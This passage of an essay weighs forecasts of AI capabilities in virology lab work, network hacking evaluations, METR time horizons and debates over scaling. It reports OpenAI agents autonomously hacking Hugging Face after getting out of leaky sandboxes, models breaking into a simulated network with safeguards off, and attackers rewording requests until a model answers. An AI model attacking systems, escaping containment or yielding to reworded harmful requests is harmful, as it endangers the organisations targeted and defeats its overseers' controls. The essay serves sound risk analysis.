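The rest of the explanation is that a gain at one stage adds little to the final count if nearly everyone gets stuck at another. Of the 53 people with language models who kept their cells alive, four also completed the other two tasks. In the internet group, five of the 42 who kept their cells alive did. A benchmark that tests one kind of problem at a time cannot measure this effect. Similarly, a model's success on single steps of a calculation did not guarantee that it could complete the whole calculation.

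Newer trials without laboratory work have found larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported in 2026 that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on eight computer-based biology tests, but less accurate than the models working alone. The novices therefore didn't get the full benefit of the models even without laboratory work. In a trial that Anthropic reported the same year, biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its model than without it, though none of the plans was judged fully workable. People with training may gain more in the laboratory too, since they can spot bad advice. No large published trial seems to have tested this or repeated the novice experiment with 2026 models.

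Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of such a repeat. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with language models would complete the three tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had overestimated the 2025 result and now expected slow progress. If models get better at helping with laboratory work as fast as they improved on the virology test, these forecasts will be too low.

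Estimates of the danger have moved surprisingly little. The forecasters in this second survey put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after learning the trial's result. Yet AI had already passed the virology test, and experts in the earlier survey had said that passing it would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people and defined an outbreak slightly differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They are still a reason for caution about statements of the form "if AI passes this test, the risk is five times as high", because people may sincerely believe such a statement and then find, once AI has passed, that the test meant less than they had thought.

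### Hacking

Forecasts about hacking have been less formal. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it started a programme of more than $100 million to help secure important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and no catastrophe had followed.

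In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend and well beyond GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because organizations using Mythos had reported many more flaws than before but had also spent much more on looking for them. The sceptics were therefore wrong about exploiting flaws, though they may have been right about finding them. The quiet release of GPT-5.5 was also weaker evidence for their view than it seemed, because Mythos was better at exploiting flaws.

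The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

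It did not stay unbeaten for long. On December 1, 2026, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every run that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

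| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". That expectation had no date, so nobody can score it strictly. But the people who had built the test underestimated the pace of progress, as did those who forecast results on the virology test and the mathematical olympiad.

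The result has limits similar to those of the virology test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. The newer model scored 100% on attacking networks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. With no defenders to evade, Zero Energy mainly tested the two abilities that had improved most.

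Evaluators also differ somewhat about how serious the danger is. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and the AI Security Institute considers its results consistent with the rating for both Astra models. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened ones. These judgements can all be right if "hardened" covers a range of protection. They don't establish how the models would do against a well-protected company whose staff were trying to stop them.

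### AI research and the length of tasks

Most forecasts about automated AI research concern the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

Forecasts of the horizon have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that in early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that it might reach eight hours by that August. It did not reach eight hours by then. Progress sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days compared with a historical 210, but there was no large jump.

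In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

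The January forecast has so far held up better than the March correction. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. This does not refute the March forecast, because METR used new, harder tasks, and Cotra had doubted that anyone could measure horizons on the old kind by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was also weak grounds for raising a forecast fourfold, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

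Forecasts of the speed of growth are easier to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's previous update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. In November, Kinniment and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. The predicted slowdown has not appeared, though the forecast period has another year to run.

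Outside checks support the growth rate of METR’s time horizons more than the exact horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings can also be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

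Another dispute is whether the horizons describe real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But that inference alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, which resembles the gap between results on the virology test and results in the laboratory.

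Part of the explanation may be that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. METR's November tests included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on such tasks too.

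The most direct evidence would be a measurement of how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026, and its report suggested, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check a forecast about time horizons against published results, but to judge the speed of research they have to rely on METR's reading of data they cannot see.

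## Weighing present claims about what scaling will achieve

The forecasts about particular tests reflect a broader disagreement over how far today's language models can go. Some researchers hold that these models have built-in limits that more scale will not remove. Others expect that scaling up present methods will be enough to produce the most dangerous capabilities. Still others think new ideas are needed but will come soon. These views conflict less than they seem, because people use "scaling" in different senses and have different end points in mind.

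### Built-in limits

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has since left Meta to start AMI Labs. In July 2026 he explained why he considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In October he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that learn how the physical world works and predict the effects of actions. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese account of the talk, he pointed out that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours.

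LeCun also said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Hacking and much of AI research are largely programming, so his argument is little reassurance about either. If he is right, progress is more likely to be slow in laboratory work.

Marcus's argument has changed too. He based his 2025 prediction about image generators on limits inherent in language models, but in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) relies more on reliability and cost. He allows that models may be improving, but thinks "they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". Even if he is right about profits, an unprofitable model can still help someone write an attack.

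Many researchers have shared the sceptics' doubts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% working in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Respondents could choose which themes to answer, and only 36% answered the one on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people.

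The survey accompanied a panel that worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel found AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for events. The survey fairly records opinion at that time, but it does not show how many respondents would have doubted that AI could break into a company's network.

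### New ideas, and how soon

Alexander, who won the bet on image generators, takes the other side in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He writes that language models "still seem to be able to convert scale to results", and that companies will not need a new paradigm while this continues. But for most of the piece he assumes, for the sake of argument, that the sceptics are right, and asks how long the new paradigm would take.

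He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something is about as long as the wait so far. The transformer appeared nine years ago and modern deep learning, by his dating, sixteen. He therefore expects another advance as big as the transformer in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, he gives a 25% chance within five years. A common version of the rule reproduces these figures:

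chance of an advance within s years = s / (t + s)

Here t is the number of years since the last one. With t = 9 and s = 3, the chance is 3/12, or 25%.

The answer depends heavily on how big an advance is needed. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes written reasoning, which he dates to 2024, and the multi-layer network, which he dates to 1967. If an advance like written reasoning would be enough, the same formula gives a 25% chance of one within about eight months. If AI needs an advance like the multi-layer network, a 25% chance takes about 20 years. The rule also predicts only that some advance of a given size will arrive, and an advance as big as the transformer might not solve the problem that limits AI.

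Alexander thinks a new paradigm would spread quickly because companies already have the computers to train it at full size. If scaling stalled, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies tried ideas they already had. The 43-year gap in his own list between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning gives some reason for doubt. But far more people and money now go into AI research than in those decades, so the next gap will probably be much shorter.

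Continual learning is the missing idea that researchers discuss most specifically. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so it can use what is in its prompt but does not keep learning from experience as a person does. Further training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the network had already learned. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that "all learning is continual" and that it is odd for the field to treat it as a special kind. He considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence, but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build systems that keep learning from their own experience.

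Proponents also disagree about how much warning a new paradigm would give. Alexander expects the new paradigm to continue from wherever language models stop, at about the same rate. *Foom & Doom 1* argues instead for an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that would need "frighteningly little training compute". If so, nobody could predict it from trends in language models. The argument's main evidence is the human brain, which shows that such efficiency is possible but not that anyone is close to achieving it.

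### What each side means by scaling

In November 2026 a panel convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) concluded that scaling, meaning more computation and data, was reaching its limits. The panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*, it thought that good new data was running short and that computation for the largest models cost too much. It expected the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

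Letting a model reason for longer also takes more computation, though during use rather than training. If next year's best model is no larger than this year's but reasons for ten times as long, the AI100 panel could say that scaling has given way to something else, while Alexander could say that it has continued.

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the report concludes that scaling up today's recipe, which already includes further training and longer reasoning, will not be enough to reach AGI. It mentions that researchers are trying to add continual learning, but its examples of a paradigm shift are more drastic, such as hardware modelled on the brain. If a company successfully added continual learning to a language model, Sutton could claim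 that the field had finally changed course, while DeepMind's researchers could call it an extension of the current approach. In the November essay *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) also lists "scaling models and data" separately from paradigm shifts, better coordination among AI agents and AI that improves itself.

| Source | What "scaling" covers | What it is supposed to reach |
|---|---|---|
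| AAAI survey | More of "current AI approaches", not defined further | AGI |
| AI100 panel | More computation and data | Further progress |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Today's recipe, including longer reasoning | AGI |
| Alexander | Whatever turns more resources into better results | AGI |

None of the four has a dangerous capability as its end point. A system could fall well short of AGI and still be very good at hacking.

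*From AGI to ASI* also describes a possible limit proposed by Alexander Lerchner, one of its contributors. He argues that present systems are good at recombining concepts that people have already defined but have no mechanism for discovering new ones. On his view, a model trained only on science from before Newton, however much of it, would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. In 1988, by contrast, Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks to have trouble with recombination itself. Lerchner's claim is plausible but hard to test, because researchers have not agreed on how to tell a new concept from an ingenious combination of old ones.

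### Making the claims scorable

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to say in advance what language models will not be able to do. He writes that no law limits language models in the way that physics prevents a tower from reaching the moon. Around 2021, he himself was fairly certain that training on next-word prediction could not produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he later admitted that he was wrong.

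The next table turns one claim from each side into a prediction that someone could score. The tasks and numbers are illustrations, and none of the people quoted above has agreed to them.

| | Built-in limit | Present methods are enough | New idea needed, and soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Any language model on public sale | A language model that differs from its predecessor only in size, data and computation | A model that keeps changing its weights while in use |
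| Task | Help beginners complete the three core tasks of Active Site's laboratory trial | Break into a hardened simulated company network while a security team defends it | Do an unfamiliar office job for three months |
| Aids | Written reasoning, web search, photographs of the work | Written reasoning and standard hacking tools, with no human help or head start | The same notes and tools as a copy with fixed weights |
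| Deadline | End of 2028 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| Prediction | Fewer than 25% of at least 150 beginners will finish | At least 10 of 20 runs will succeed | It will make at most half as many errors in the third month as the copy |

The laboratory prediction follows from LeCun's view that the physical world is the hard part. In the 2025 trial, 5.2% of the beginners with language models finished, so 25% would be a large increase. If the share stayed below 25%, the prediction would be right, but LeCun's explanation might still be wrong, since beginners could fail for lack of manual skill. If nobody repeats the trial, the prediction will remain untested.

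The hacking prediction calls for a test with defenders, which the AI Security Institute's hardest test lacked. But the prediction is hard to score, because outsiders cannot tell whether a new model differs from the last one only in size, data and computation unless the developer discloses it. Without that disclosure, a successful attack would show that the model is dangerous, but not whether the claim about scale was right. People who have to defend networks would care much more about the danger than about the claim.

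The prediction about new ideas needs a probability as well as a date. If an optimist gives it a 25% chance, neither outcome refutes them. One common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a more confident forecast of 5% scores slightly better than the 25% forecast (0.0025 against 0.06), but if it does happen, the 5% forecast scores much worse (0.90 against 0.56). A fair comparison of two people needs many such forecasts.

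### How much a failure should change the odds

When a model fails a test, the question is how much more likely that failure would be if it marked a lasting limit, meaning one that later models of the same general kind will share. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the failure if the limit is lasting ÷ chance of the failure if it is not)

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that a particular weakness is a lasting limit.

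| Evidence | Chance if the limit is lasting | Chance if it is not | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails without aids | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 1 to 3.8 | 21% |
| Three generations of models fail on fresh items, with written steps and tools | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A single failure without written steps or tools is very weak evidence that later models will fail too, because models often fail at things that their successors can do. Repeated failure is much stronger evidence if three generations of models fail on fresh items even when they can write out their steps and use tools. Fresh items rule out memorized answers, written steps and tools are the most common remedies, and three generations give developers time to find others.

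The starting point still matters. After the same repeated failure, someone who began at 5% would move to about 17%, and someone who began at 50% would move to 80%. They would still disagree, but both should raise their odds by the same factor.

The ratio of 4 applies to the three generations together. Multiplying by 4 for each generation would be a mistake, because successive models share much of their design and training data and tend to fail for the same reasons.

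How the tester found the failure also matters. Suppose a tester tries 20 unrelated tasks and reports only one that all three generations failed. If there is a 20% chance that all three fail any given task even without a lasting limit, the chance that they all fail at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.8^20, about 99%. The tester would almost certainly have a failure to report with or without a lasting limit, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 1. This is a good reason to choose the task before looking at the results, and to publish the tasks that models passed.

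### From toy tasks to hacking and laboratory work

Even a lasting limit on a toy task may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. GPT-6 Astra failed most of Hu and colleagues' picture prompts but broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network, so anyone judging it by its pictures would have badly underestimated it. Test results can also lead people to overestimate a model, as the gap between the virology test and the laboratory trial showed.

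Toy tasks have the advantage of isolating one ability, so a failure is easier to interpret than a failed eight-week experiment. But many of them allow only one attempt and give the model no feedback. A hacker usually learns within seconds whether a password or a piece of attack code works, and can try again, so a model can recover from the kind of error that ruins a long multiplication. Feedback in laboratory work is slower and less clear. A mistake may take days to kill the cells, and a beginner may not know which step was wrong. A test with one attempt and no feedback is therefore probably a better guide to laboratory work than to hacking, though nobody seems to have measured this directly.

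A better toy task for hacking would let the model try things, see the results and change its plan, but punish noisy attempts, as a security team would. A better task for laboratory work would hide the result of each step until the model had taken several more. Researchers could then check whether scores on these tasks predict results in realistic trials. Until the scores are shown to do so, puzzle results give little support for confident claims that models can or cannot help with weapons or break-ins.

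### Does danger require systematicity?

A model does not have to be fully systematic to be dangerous, because an attacker often needs only one way in. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a computer network has ten independent weak points and that a model has a 30% chance of exploiting each. Most of its attempts would fail, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

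The result is very different when every step has to work. If a laboratory procedure has ten steps and a model has a 70% chance of giving adequate guidance on each, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Neither figure is realistic, because real weak points and steps are not independent and people can repair some mistakes. But the contrast still explains why arbitrary gaps matter less when there are many routes to success than when there is only one.

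AI agents without full systematicity have already carried out a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that the agents did what people had asked of them, and that their "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but he is explaining how the agents got out, and he takes for granted that they were able to carry out the attack.

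Automated AI research may not need full systematicity either. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* argues that language models might automate the kind of research that has improved them since 2022 and still not lead to AGI. This research often has a clear measure of success, such as a higher test score, and an agent that gets stuck can be replaced until one succeeds. The argument is strongest for engineering problems with automatic checks and weaker for deciding what to measure, where METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

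A lack of systematicity makes a model more dangerous in one respect. Griffiths and colleagues noted that models could refuse a harmful request in one form and answer it after a change in spelling or tone. An attacker can keep rewording a request until the model answers, so the developer has to make the model refuse every version. Similar gaps in the model's abilities do not always stop the attack.

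### Does past progress predict more?

Optimists can point to a trend that has held across six orders of magnitude, and Carlini wonders who has the burden of proof when someone says it will continue for three more. He nevertheless suspects that something will eventually get in the way, though he has "no earthly idea" what. He would not be surprised if language models beat experts at most intellectual work within three to five years of March 2025, or if progress plateaued instead.

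His example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and astronauts landed on the moon in 1969. An observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected moon bases soon. But within five years of its peak, the budget share had halved, and after 1972 nobody landed on the moon for more than half a century. The engineering still worked, but the government stopped spending at the rate that had driven the progress.

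Spending on language models can't keep growing at its past rate either. Carlini estimates that the cost of the most expensive training run rose about a thousandfold in five years, from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. That figure covers more than one training run, so it isn't directly comparable, but a thousand times as much would be $10 trillion, which is more than any company could pay.

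This is a good argument against extrapolating spending but a weaker one against extrapolating abilities, which also improve with better chips and algorithms. Carlini's own test for faster progress was whether developers would show, within a year or two, how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. He thought this had perhaps already begun with DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts at hard problems. Such methods let developers generate some of their training data, at least where they can check the answers.

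The length of tasks that models can complete has also grown steadily while developers kept changing their methods, so further growth in the near term is more likely than a sudden stop. This does not make scale alone a good bet, since it was clearly responsible for only one of the ten reversals in the record of sceptical claims. Extrapolating the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding whatever further growth requires.

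### Probabilities and precautions

The harms of underestimating and overestimating a model's abilities are very unequal. Hospitals and power companies may be unprepared if people underestimate a model's ability to attack networks, and a developer that has publicly released the model's weights cannot take them back. Overestimating that ability wastes money, delays useful products and makes later warnings less believable. Fear also does harm. Forlini reports that some staff at leading AI companies and the AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

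A simple rule shows how these costs should affect a decision. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the danger × harm the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm. It is worth taking if the probability of that harm is above 2%. Someone who thinks the probability is 20% and someone who thinks it is 50% should both support it, without first settling their argument about scaling. If the precaution cost $15 million, the threshold would be 30% and they would disagree. People therefore need to agree much less about scaling to support inexpensive measures, such as fixing known software flaws or testing models before release, than to support a long halt to training.

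The size of the harm should be counted only once in this calculation. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 1% but reports 10% because the harm would be terrible. Anyone who then multiplies that 10% by the harm counts the harm twice, and will take precautions that the forecaster's real belief would not justify.

An inflated probability can also mislead people for whom overestimating a model is the dangerous mistake. A hospital, for example, might rely on an AI system to find flaws in its software and cut the number of people who check that software. A security team defending against AI attacks and a manager buying AI defences need the same unbiased estimate of what models can do, though the team should allow for models being more capable than estimated and the manager for their being less capable.

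Public statements often mix the two questions. LeCun told Forlini that it is "incredibly destructive", and terrible marketing, for executives to warn that AI could kill everyone. His objection is a reason to speak carefully, but not evidence that the danger is small. Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that employees there "earnestly believe" AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" is consistent with a probability of 1% or 60%, which would justify very different precautions.
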